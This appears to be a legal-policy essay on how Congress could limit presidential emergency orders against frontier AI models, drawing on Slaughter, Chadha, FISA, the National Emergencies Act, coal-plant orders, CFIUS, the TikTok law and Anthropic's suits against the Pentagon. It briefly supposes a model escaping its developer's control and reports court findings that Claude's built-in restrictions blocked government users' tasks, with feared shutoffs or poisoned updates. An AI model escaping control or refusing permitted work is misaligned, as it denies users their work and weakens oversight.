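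The President's claim of authority to stop an attack goes back at least to the *Prize Cases* (1863), in which the Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports. The Court said that a President facing a war must meet it without waiting for Congress. No statute had forbidden the blockade, so even this precedent does not prove that he could defy one. Still, if a foreign army were using a model on an American server to shut down power stations, a judge would be unlikely to rule that the President had to wait for the Secretary of Commerce to sign a finding. Subsection (l) contains no express exception for such an attack, so this is the case in which a court is most likely to refuse to apply it. The exception proposed earlier, for interrupting an attack under way, would remove most of that risk with little drawback.

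If a model escaped its developer's control by accident, with no foreign enemy behind it, the President would have a weaker legal claim to act than he would in an attack, although most people would want him to act. Congress can solve this problem by giving him the power to respond to such accidents, as section 8 does. An order that followed the statute would then have the strongest legal footing Jackson described.

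Real orders will seldom fit one row. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, applied to all foreigners, and ended up shutting out Americans too. A President who expected a lawsuit would describe his order in the language of the bottom row, and the outcome might depend on whether the judge considered the order's effects or the President's description of it.

### Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

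If Congress lets officials act quickly, it can cancel an order it dislikes only by passing a new law. Over about 50 years, it enacted nearly 300 provisions, known as legislative vetoes, that let it cancel executive actions without one, but *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the practice. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration service let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives then passed a resolution to deport him, as a statute allowed. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President.

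A clause letting the Senate or House cancel an emergency order would therefore be invalid. Congress could cancel the order by passing a law, but the President would probably veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. A better rule would end each order on a fixed day unless a new law extends it, so the President would have to persuade Congress to keep it in force. But members would then be voting on a single company's product while that company and its rivals lobbied them.

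Congress can give away a power by simple majority, but if the President wants to keep it, taking it back may require a majority large enough to override a veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch called this a ratchet in a concurring opinion in June 2026. Commerce's power over exports is a good example because ECRA has no expiry date.

### Who can fire the regulator

Gorsuch was writing in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court took another tool from Congress. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without accusing her of misconduct, although the law allowed commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29 the Court ruled for him, six to three. It held that officials who exercise the President's executive power must be removable at will, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the precedent Congress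 had relied on to create dozens of independent agencies.

The Court said that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues in court. A frontier AI regulator would do much the same. Congress could still create an AI commission with members from both parties, but the President could dismiss any member for reaching a conclusion the President dislikes about a favoured company.

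The ruling does not cover the Federal Reserve or specialized courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office while her case continued. The vote was five to four, Ballotpedia reported, and the Court left open whether he could eventually remove her for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats *Cook* as upholding the governors' protection, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. Neither reading helps an AI agency, because the Federal Reserve's special treatment rests on the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which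 Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816.

The Court also did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, from removal. The Under Secretary for AI Security in the FRONTIER Act would probably be one, since the Secretary of Commerce fills that job without a Senate vote. Before *Slaughter*, the Court accepted removal protection for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. Protection for the Under Secretary would probably fail because that official would write regulations and license auditors. A chief tester who only ran evaluations and reported the results would have a better chance. In *Slaughter*, the Court noted that not every federal office carries executive power, and cited an older distinction between enforcing the law and investigating or informing. Congress could use that distinction to protect officials who measure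 a model's dangers, while leaving the order itself to someone the President can dismiss. No court has approved such an arrangement for AI, and the argument for it would be weaker if the tester could compel companies to hand over their models.

Career staff's job protections are also uncertain. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents still support them. Gorsuch pointed out that a 2026 rule had already moved tens of thousands of government jobs outside the usual protections. If CAISI's researchers lost those protections, they could be fired over an inconvenient test result.

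The Congressional Research Service lists some substitutes. Congress could require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, a supermajority that needs a vote from the minority party, and Senate confirmation for more posts. These rules can stop a President from using an agency, but they make it easier for him to disable one. According to the dissent in *Slaughter*, the FTC was down to two commissioners. If an AI commission needed three members to issue an emergency order, a President who wanted no orders could leave the seats empty.

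*Slaughter* also left the FTC administering about 80 statutes without the protection that Congress attached to them. Gorsuch wrote that the powers of the independent agencies "have just been reassigned to the President". Section 8's emergency power could likewise survive without its limit if a court struck down subsection (l) alone, which strengthens the case for making the power lapse with that subsection.

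### Delegation to officials and private auditors

Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but in practice this rule, called nondelegation, requires very little. Under the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a statute must contain an "intelligible principle", making clear the general policy an agency must follow and the limits of its power. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935.

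The FRONTIER Act should easily survive a nondelegation challenge, since it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and dollars. The reported Senate draft would be more vulnerable if it let officials block any "unsafe" model without defining the word, but courts have accepted standards as loose as "public interest". Justice Gorsuch wants the Court to apply the nondelegation rule more strictly now that the President controls the agencies. He was in the minority in 2025, but a careful drafter would still define the danger in the statute, because a vague standard also gives officials more discretion.

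Private auditors raise a separate problem. The 2025 case concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund subsidizing telephone and internet service. The Court allowed this because the company was "broadly subordinate" to the commission. Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* explains that the Court therefore did not decide whether a special rule applies when Congress gives real power to a private body. Such a rule may exist, since in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the rest of the industry.

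Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO inspects and recommends, while the Under Secretary licenses it and writes the rules, so the IVO appears sufficiently subordinate to the government. Bullock complained that a developer could ignore an auditor's advice without penalty. Making every recommendation binding at once would fix that, but it would give a private company power over its client with no official in between. Congress could instead require the Under Secretary to adopt or reject each disputed recommendation within, say, 14 days and give reasons, so that the developer would be obeying the government. The drawback is that a White House appointee could reject good advice.

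### The tools Congress still has

These cases took away most of Congress's control over who makes decisions about frontier models, but Congress can still control what those officials may decide. *Slaughter* itself says that the President is "not all powerful" and cites the steel seizure case. Congress can therefore define the danger that justifies an order, limit how long the order lasts, and forbid everything else. It can also require written findings, notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, such as those in the APA. Procedural rules for AI orders alone would be more specific but would work the same way.

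Expiry dates are safe because a power that Congress grants for five years ends after five years whether or not the President agrees. They are also the simplest answer to Gorsuch's ratchet, since the President would have to ask Congress for the power again.

Congress's control over spending is another strong tool. The Constitution forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a spending law could bar the use of funds to restrict a frontier model except under section 8. An official who knowingly broke that condition could face prosecution, although the Justice Department would have to bring the case. Such conditions usually last only a year, and Congress could not use them to take over a power that belongs to the President alone, for example by refusing to pay for a passport that reflects his policy on Jerusalem.

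Finally, Congress can send disputes to court and tell judges how closely to review the executive's decisions. Jackson thought emergency powers were compatible with free government only if someone outside the executive controlled them. *Egan* allows such review where Congress has "specifically" provided for it, but section 8 uses the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which judges often apply leniently when officials cite national security. Congress could instead direct the court to decide for itself whether the evidence shows an imminent catastrophic risk.

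## How earlier limits on emergency and national-security powers have worked

Congress has tried most of these tools before. It has made one procedure exclusive, put expiry dates on emergency powers, set deadlines for officials and sent disputes to court. Results under five such statutes range from deadlines that officials mostly met to a ban that the President declined to enforce for a year.

### Wiretaps and the first exclusive-means clause

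The closest model for subsection (l) is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Congress passed it after a Senate investigation found that Presidents of both parties had spied on Americans without warrants. To tap a phone in the United States for foreign intelligence, officials must normally show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the tap first but must then apply to the court within seven days (originally 24 hours).

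Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance. Negotiators rejected the House's wording, "exclusive statutory means", which would have left room for a President to claim a constitutional power to conduct surveillance outside those laws. Congress also made it a crime for officials to carry out such surveillance "except as authorized by statute".

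In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without FISA orders if the agency believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. He renewed the authorization about every 45 days. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and the Justice Department published a 42-page defence the next month.

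The department argued that Congress had already approved the program. A resolution enacted a week after the September 11 attacks let the President use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Supreme Court had held that the resolution allowed the military to detain enemy fighters, although the text did not mention detention. The department said the resolution also authorized wiretaps, which therefore fell within FISA's exception for surveillance authorized by statute. In case a court disagreed, the department also argued that FISA was unconstitutional to the extent that it stopped the President from tracking an enemy in wartime.

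The argument from the resolution was weak. FISA lets officials wiretap without a court order for only 15 days after Congress declares war. Congress is unlikely to have removed that limit without saying so, especially since it amended other parts of FISA a month after passing the resolution. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument that the resolution authorized military trials at Guantánamo Bay.

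No court ruling against the program survived appeal, however. A federal judge in Detroit found it unlawful in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. Another judge ruled for an Islamic charity and its lawyers, but a different appeals court reversed the ruling because FISA did not clearly allow damages claims against the government.

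Officials inside the government had more effect. In March 2004 senior Justice Department lawyers refused to certify part of the surveillance program as lawful. Bush renewed the program without their certification, then changed it when they prepared to resign. In January 2007, two weeks after Democrats took control of Congress, the administration announced that it had put the program under the FISA court's supervision.

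Congress tightened the clause in 2008. Only an "express statutory authorization" for surveillance can now create another exception, so a general resolution on the use of force would not be enough. No President has publicly claimed the power to override the new wording. But Presidents have had less reason to, because the same act let the government target foreigners abroad without individual court orders, which legalized much of what Bush had done. The act also gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped him.

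Subsection (l) is stricter than the 2008 wording, since another statute must refer to section 8 expressly. It could not prevent the constitutional argument, which Congress can discourage but only a court can reject. An AI developer would find it easier to sue than a wiretap target did, because it would know when the government had shut down its model. The immunity for telephone companies sets a bad precedent, because a developer that expects Congress to grant it immunity later has less reason to refuse an unlawful request.

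### National emergencies that Presidents renew

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was another attempt to control powers that Presidents had accumulated. The President must publish a declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. A declaration can unlock powers in about 150 statutory provisions, according to a Brennan Center count cited in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026). The act does not define an emergency, require findings or provide for judicial review. Its main limit is that a declaration ends after one year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it.

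That limit has ended few emergencies. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every President since has renewed it. Renewing it takes only a brief notice, and letting it lapse could end the sanctions that depend on it, so even a President who didn't want extra power would have a good reason to renew it.

Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers that did not go to the President. After *Chadha*, Congress had to replace this with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The act also requires each chamber to consider a vote on ending the emergency every six months, but Congress ignored this requirement for four decades.

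Congress first used its procedure for ending a national emergency in 2019. It had given Donald Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he wanted, so he declared an emergency to take more from military construction funds. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution. In March, the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution in September, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override in October again fell short of two-thirds. The emergency lasted until Joe Biden revoked it on his first day in office.

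A chamber can avoid even a guaranteed vote, because it controls its own rules. In March 2025 the House majority sought to avoid a vote on one of Trump's tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that no day in the rest of the session would count as a calendar day toward the act's deadline for a vote, so the deadline could not arrive.

Reformers want national emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019, and members of both parties have since reintroduced versions of it. It would end an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it, and would require another vote each year. Most emergencies in force rely only on IEEPA, the sanctions law, and Lee's original bill exempted such emergencies.

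The ARTICLE ONE Act would require the President to win a majority in Congress to continue an emergency, whereas today Congress needs two-thirds to end one over his veto. If an AI statute used the same rule, a justified order could lapse, and a dangerous model could return to use, because Congress was deadlocked or in recess. The judge-approved extensions proposed earlier for section 8 would avoid that problem.

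### Seven emergency orders for one power plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, enacted in 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run when the Secretary finds an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage or "other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that Congress added a 90-day limit in 2015, but only for orders that may conflict with environmental rules. The Secretary can renew those orders for as long as he or she considers necessary.

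Officials had mostly used the power for short crises. Of the 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 involved storms, heat waves or other weather. One 2023 order in Texas lasted four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders before 2025 kept two Virginia coal units available for nearly 21 months while workers built a transmission facility. The department's 1981 regulations treat an emergency as something unexpected, and the department wrote at the time that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself".

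On May 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements, and Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Klass and Owen write in *The President and the Power Grid* that the Energy Department had never before issued such an order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. Officials in Trump's first term had considered using such orders to save coal plants but worried that doing so was unlawful.

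The second order, in August 2025, undercut the idea of a temporary emergency. In a passage that Kranz quotes, the department said the conditions were "likely to continue in subsequent years". It has renewed the Campbell order every 90 days or so since then, and has done the same at other plants. The Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), together with the late-2025 orders that Kranz lists, give these totals up to November 30, 2026:

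| Plant | First order | Orders so far |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | May 2025 | 7 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | May 2025 | 7 |
| Centralia, Washington | December 2025 | 4 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | December 2025 | 4 |
| Culley, Indiana | December 2025 | 4 |
| Craig, Colorado | December 2025 | 4 |
| Stanton, Florida | June 2026 | 3 |

That makes 33 orders to keep seven plants open. Some published totals are higher because they include orders for storms and heat waves. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026), for example, counted 43 orders and extensions of every kind by early April. Campbell's seventh order runs until February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the plant's planned closing date.

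Some of the plants have been of little use. Utility Dive found that, of the six plants that received orders in 2025, one had not operated at all under its order and another had run for a single two-week stretch. The Craig unit was out of service when its first order arrived. The first Campbell order alone cost $53 million net of the plant's revenue, according to Kranz, and Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, reports that the owner has now spent more than $300 million.

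The government had a serious argument for acting early. Demand from data centres and factories was growing, and a closed plant may not be available when a blackout comes. According to *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a Notice & Comment blog post on the oral argument, the government insisted that it should not have to wait for the blackouts to begin. Officials could make the same argument about a developer that is about to publish a model's weights. But the developer may publish them within the hour, while Michigan had known since 2021 that the Campbell plant would close.

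On September 11, 2026, almost 16 months after the first order, three D.C. Circuit judges ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department itself, rather than by the states. They found that a planned retirement did not qualify. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the court's view that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions".

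The order that the judges set aside had expired in August 2025, but they could still hear the case under the exception for short disputes that are likely to recur, which both sides had asked them to apply. The case did not include the five later Campbell orders that the department had issued by the time of the ruling. Between the day of the ruling and November 30, the department renewed its orders for all seven plants.

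Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, describes the November renewal of the Campbell order as defiance. The department did disregard the court's reasoning, but the judgment covered only the first order, and the department had asked the full court to rehear the case. Howland (2026), in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, reports that the court has since rejected the department's bid to overturn the ruling. The department could still go to the Supreme Court.

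Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since the Secretary of Commerce can keep renewing a final order every 90 days while a court considers an earlier one. Congress could treat the whole series as one order, with wording such as this:

> A court reviewing an emergency order shall also review every renewal of it. If the court holds the order unlawful, each renewal that rests on substantially the same facts ends at once.

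A government with new evidence could still issue a new order. A court might misjudge the danger and release a harmful model with a single ruling, though an appeals court could pause that ruling.

How a statute defines an emergency matters as much as its time limit. The judges in the Campbell case read "emergency" narrowly, partly because states have regulated power plants for almost a century and the Federal Power Act preserves that role. Courts have no comparable history to rely on for frontier AI, so the loose definition of "imminent" in section 8 is more dangerous.

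Three states and a group of environmental organizations challenged the order that disrupted Consumers Energy's plans. The company did not challenge it, and joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs from customers. A statute that lets only the AI developer sue may likewise produce few lawsuits, so Congress should also let customers who lose access to a model sue.

### Foreign investment reviews and the Ralls case

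The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It has 45 days for a first review and 45 for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide whether to block the purchase. He can block it only if he finds credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security, and the statute bars courts from reviewing his findings.

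In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States told Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days. Neither he nor the committee showed Ralls the evidence.

Ralls sued, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had taken its property without due process. The ban on judicial review covered the President's decision but did not clearly cover how he reached it. The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it, but that officials could keep the classified evidence secret. Despite the ruling, Ralls settled with the government in 2015 and sold the wind farms.

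The *Ralls* rule is a useful compromise between section 8, which promises a developer all the evidence, and the June letter, which gave Anthropic almost none. The company would at least have seen any unclassified test results and could have answered them. For that answer to have any effect, Congress would also have to let a judge examine the classified evidence and overturn the decision, which the investment law does not do.

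The committee's deadlines have worked fairly well, but companies can extend them by withdrawing a filing and submitting it again. They often do so, sometimes at the committee's suggestion, because the alternative is a refusal. When Japan's Nippon Steel tried to buy U.S. Steel, the committee let it refile in September 2024, which moved the decision past the presidential election. Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. Trump approved it in June, after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share" with a veto over some business decisions. The two Presidents applied the same legal standard and reached opposite results within six months. The deadlines forced each of them to decide but did little to limit what the government could demand in return for approval.

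### The TikTok law

Unlike the other statutes, which limit what officials may do, the TikTok law of April 2024 required a result that the next President did not want. It barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was a prospective buyer, that the sale had made significant progress and that binding agreements were in place.

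The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. Trump made no certification and instead signed five orders between January and September 2025 telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The last order approved a plan for a new American-led company, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the deadline.

Under the law, an app store could owe $5,000 for each user who downloaded or updated TikTok, or $850 billion if all 170 million American users did so. Apple and Google removed the app in January because of this threat, but restored it in February after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would face no liability. Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the law, so her assurance removed the immediate risk.

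Trump ignored both the deadline Congress set in the TikTok law and its conditions for extending it, though supporters of his approach can fairly say that it produced the sale Congress wanted without taking the app away from its users. A future President could similarly decline to enforce the FRONTIER Act's audit duties and tell a favoured developer that nobody will collect the fines. The bill's role for state attorneys general is a partial safeguard that the TikTok law lacked.

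### What the five cases have in common

These cases are a poor guide to how often legal limits hold. They are well known because something went wrong or they ended up in court, while thousands of routine FISA applications and investment reviews attracted no attention. Three of the main disputes, over the border emergency, the power plants and TikTok, involved the same President. None of the cases concerned a product that changes as quickly as a frontier model. They are more useful for finding weak points in a draft statute than for predicting whether a President will obey it.

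| Statute | Trigger | Expiry | Renewal | Reviewer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Often 90 days for an American target | A court must approve | Special court, in advance | Bush bypassed it from 2001 to 2007; Congress tightened the clause in 2008 |
| National Emergencies Act | The President declares an emergency, which the act does not define | One year | President publishes a notice | Congress, which needs two-thirds to overcome a veto | Emergencies last for decades; both override votes in 2019 failed |
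| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Secretary of Energy finds an emergency | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental rules | The same Secretary renews | Federal appeals court, afterwards | 33 orders for seven plants; renewals continued after the court's ruling |
| Foreign investment law | Credible evidence that a foreign owner might threaten security | None for a ban; about 120 days to reach a decision | Companies may withdraw and refile | Courts, on procedure only | Officials usually decide on time; Ralls won access to evidence |
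| TikTok law | Chinese ownership after a fixed date | None for the ban | One extension of up to 90 days, on three conditions | Courts, on whether the law was valid | Upheld, then unenforced for a year |

Expiry dates did little when the official who held the power could also renew it. The Secretary of Energy and successive Presidents found it easier to sign another notice than to give up a power, and their opponents then had to win a lawsuit or a two-thirds vote in Congress. FISA worked better in ordinary cases because officials needed a judge's approval to continue, but President George W. Bush secretly bypassed the judges.

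## Whether courts would enforce the limits

The judges in the Campbell coal plant case could decide it because the Federal Power Act lets people harmed by an order ask a court to review it. ECRA, which Commerce used against Anthropic, bars most such review. If Congress enacted good limits but gave developers no way to sue, officials would follow those limits only when they wanted to.

### What a developer needs in order to sue

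A plaintiff needs a cause of action, a law that entitles it to bring the claim. Plaintiffs suing federal officials usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets anyone harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set that action aside. The President is not an agency under the APA, so plaintiffs sue the officials who carry out his orders.

The plaintiff also needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and a court could fix. A developer has such an injury if officials have restricted its model. Customers may have more trouble showing that the government caused theirs. Because the June letter barred only foreign users, the government could have argued that Anthropic caused an American customer's loss. The customer would have had a good answer, since the Supreme Court accepts injuries caused by another company's predictable reaction to a government order.

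An APA plaintiff must challenge a final action, one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The action need not look official. In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin held that Hegseth's social media post banning military contractors from any business with Anthropic was a final action. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order it. Lin rejected this argument, which would have protected the most plainly unlawful orders from review. But she found no final action by five other agencies, including NASA, that had only taken steps toward complying with the President's ban on Anthropic's products.

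The judge then reviews the record, meaning the documents officials had when they decided. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. A judge can look beyond the record if there are signs of bad faith. Lin admitted an email from Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo. In it, he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, two days after he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

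Finally, the plaintiff needs a useful remedy. A court can cancel an action, forbid officials to repeat it, or send it back to the agency for more work while leaving it in force. Lin noted that the D.C. Circuit had chosen the last option for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had blacklisted, because it found only procedural errors. A developer could win in the same way and still be unable to sell its model. The APA does not provide damages, so even a developer that won completely would not be compensated for lost sales.

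### What the export law takes away

Section 4821(a) of Title 50 exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from "sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706" of Title 5, which contains the Administrative Procedure Act. Sections 701 to 706 contain the right to sue, the arbitrary-and-capricious test and the courts' power to compel action that officials have delayed. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request export records, although ECRA has its own confidentiality rules.

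Congress could have written a narrower exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act. That Act exempts its regulations only from sections 551 to 559, not from the APA's judicial review chapter, and normally requires at least 30 days for public comment.

Developers can still bring constitutional claims against an export order, because courts treat such claims as barred only when Congress has said so very clearly. After the June letter, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was punishing it for its speech or had denied it due process, including the right Ralls won to see unclassified evidence. The speech claim would have been harder to prove than its speech claim against the Pentagon, because Commerce sent the letter, though Hegseth celebrated it, and no published Commerce document mentions Anthropic's opinions.

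A developer can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or outside their legal powers. The leading export case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its export blacklist over forced labour, and the mill argued that ECRA did not allow this. To win, the mill had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Showing that Commerce had reasoned badly or adopted the weaker of two readings was not enough. The trial judge refused to block the listing, and the appeals court affirmed ([Justia](), 2022).

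The Supreme Court said in 2025 that ultra vires claims, which argue that an official acted without legal authority, rarely succeed. Judge Lin accepted most of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its ultra vires claim against the President's order to stop using the company's products.

This standard would have made a lawsuit over the June letter harder for Anthropic to win. Anthropic's best statutory argument was that Commerce had skipped the interagency process, but Commerce could have relied on its separate power to notify companies individually. A judge might have thought Anthropic had the better reading of the statute and still ruled for Commerce because the prohibition was not clear enough.

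A company could instead disobey and defend itself when the government tried to punish it. ECRA preserves a formal hearing before Commerce can impose most civil penalties, and a criminal court would have to decide whether the order was valid. But few executives would risk 20 years in prison to get a ruling on what "export" means.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer sue over a letter that breaks its exclusivity rule, but a letter citing some lesser danger would remain behind ECRA's exemption. Congress could add a sentence to section 4821:

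> Sections 701 through 706 of title 5 apply to any restriction on a frontier model under this subchapter.

Officials would have to assemble a record quickly, and some would lose enforcement time to lawsuits. The change would not affect ordinary export controls on chips and machine tools.

### How closely judges look

The government's favourite precedent on deference is *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a ban on most travel from several countries, most of them Muslim-majority. The immigration statute let the President bar any foreigners whose entry he found harmful to the country, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it "exudes deference to the President in every clause". The Court would not review whether the President's findings were persuasive. It also rejected a religious discrimination claim, despite Trump's earlier call for a ban on Muslims,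 because the policy had a plausible security purpose.

A government lawyer would cite the case if a developer accused Commerce of bad motives. But the case concerned foreigners seeking to enter the country, an area where courts have deferred to the government for more than a century. The statute in that case also set almost no conditions. If Congress requires officials to find a particular danger and support that finding with test results, a judge has more to check.

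Judges are just as reluctant to decide whether an emergency is real. The lawsuits over Trump's border wall were mainly about whether spending laws covered the wall. He also declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA, the sanctions law, to impose duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and up to 145% on most Chinese goods, Faegre Drinker reports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court did not decide whether those emergencies were real. Six justices ruled on February 20 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

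The six justices disagreed about the reason. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two colleagues agreed with the result but did not join those parts. Roberts stated, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). A developer can therefore quote him against an emergency order on AI, but a lower court does not have to follow reasoning that only three justices endorsed.

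The ruling is final. It helps a developer more when officials stretch the meaning of a statute's words than when the statute plainly grants the power. Commerce stretched the word "export" if it treated a foreigner's use of a chatbot as one. IEEPA, for example, expressly lets the President prohibit transactions with foreigners, and a ban on foreign subscriptions would not look like a tax.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also helps developers less than it first appears to. The Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading as they had since 1984. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, worries about the effect on BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it blacklists foreign companies. But the Court based its decision on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections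 that do not apply to actions under ECRA. In an ultra vires case, the plaintiff still has to show a clear violation. The decision also left in place an older rule that lets judges defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations, such as the BIS definition of "release".

These cases, together with the Campbell ruling, in which judges did define "emergency", suggest that judges will decide what a statute's words mean but prefer not to decide whether the President is right about a danger. Congress should therefore write its limits as defined terms and specific steps, because a phrase like "if the Secretary considers it necessary" gives a judge almost nothing to interpret.

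### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

On March 9, Anthropic went to court over the two supply chain designations that Hegseth had made six days earlier. It challenged one in California and the other in Washington.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The defence statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which she read to mean covert acts. Anthropic had stated its objections openly, and the government conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also found that the officials had worked backwards from the result, preparing the factual basis one business day after Hegseth announced it. In court they first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then argued instead that it might send a poisoned update. She concluded that they had retaliated against the company for criticizing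 the government.

The statute's procedural rules gave her further grounds. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He repeated the statutory phrase but discussed no measures. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

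On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The civilian procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute during a military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. On the speech claim, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

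Part of the conflict comes from the statutes' wording, since "any person" is much broader than "adversary". Besides the designation, Lin was reviewing Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. But the judges also read similar facts differently. One of the incidents in which Claude refused tasks was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that nothing suggested malice or even negligence.

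Katsas's reading of the statute is open to doubt. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. An essay in Just Security argues that judges should defer to expertise but not to a pretext, and should compare the official reason with the record. That rule would help judges without technical training, because they can still notice that a memo was written after the decision it was supposed to support.

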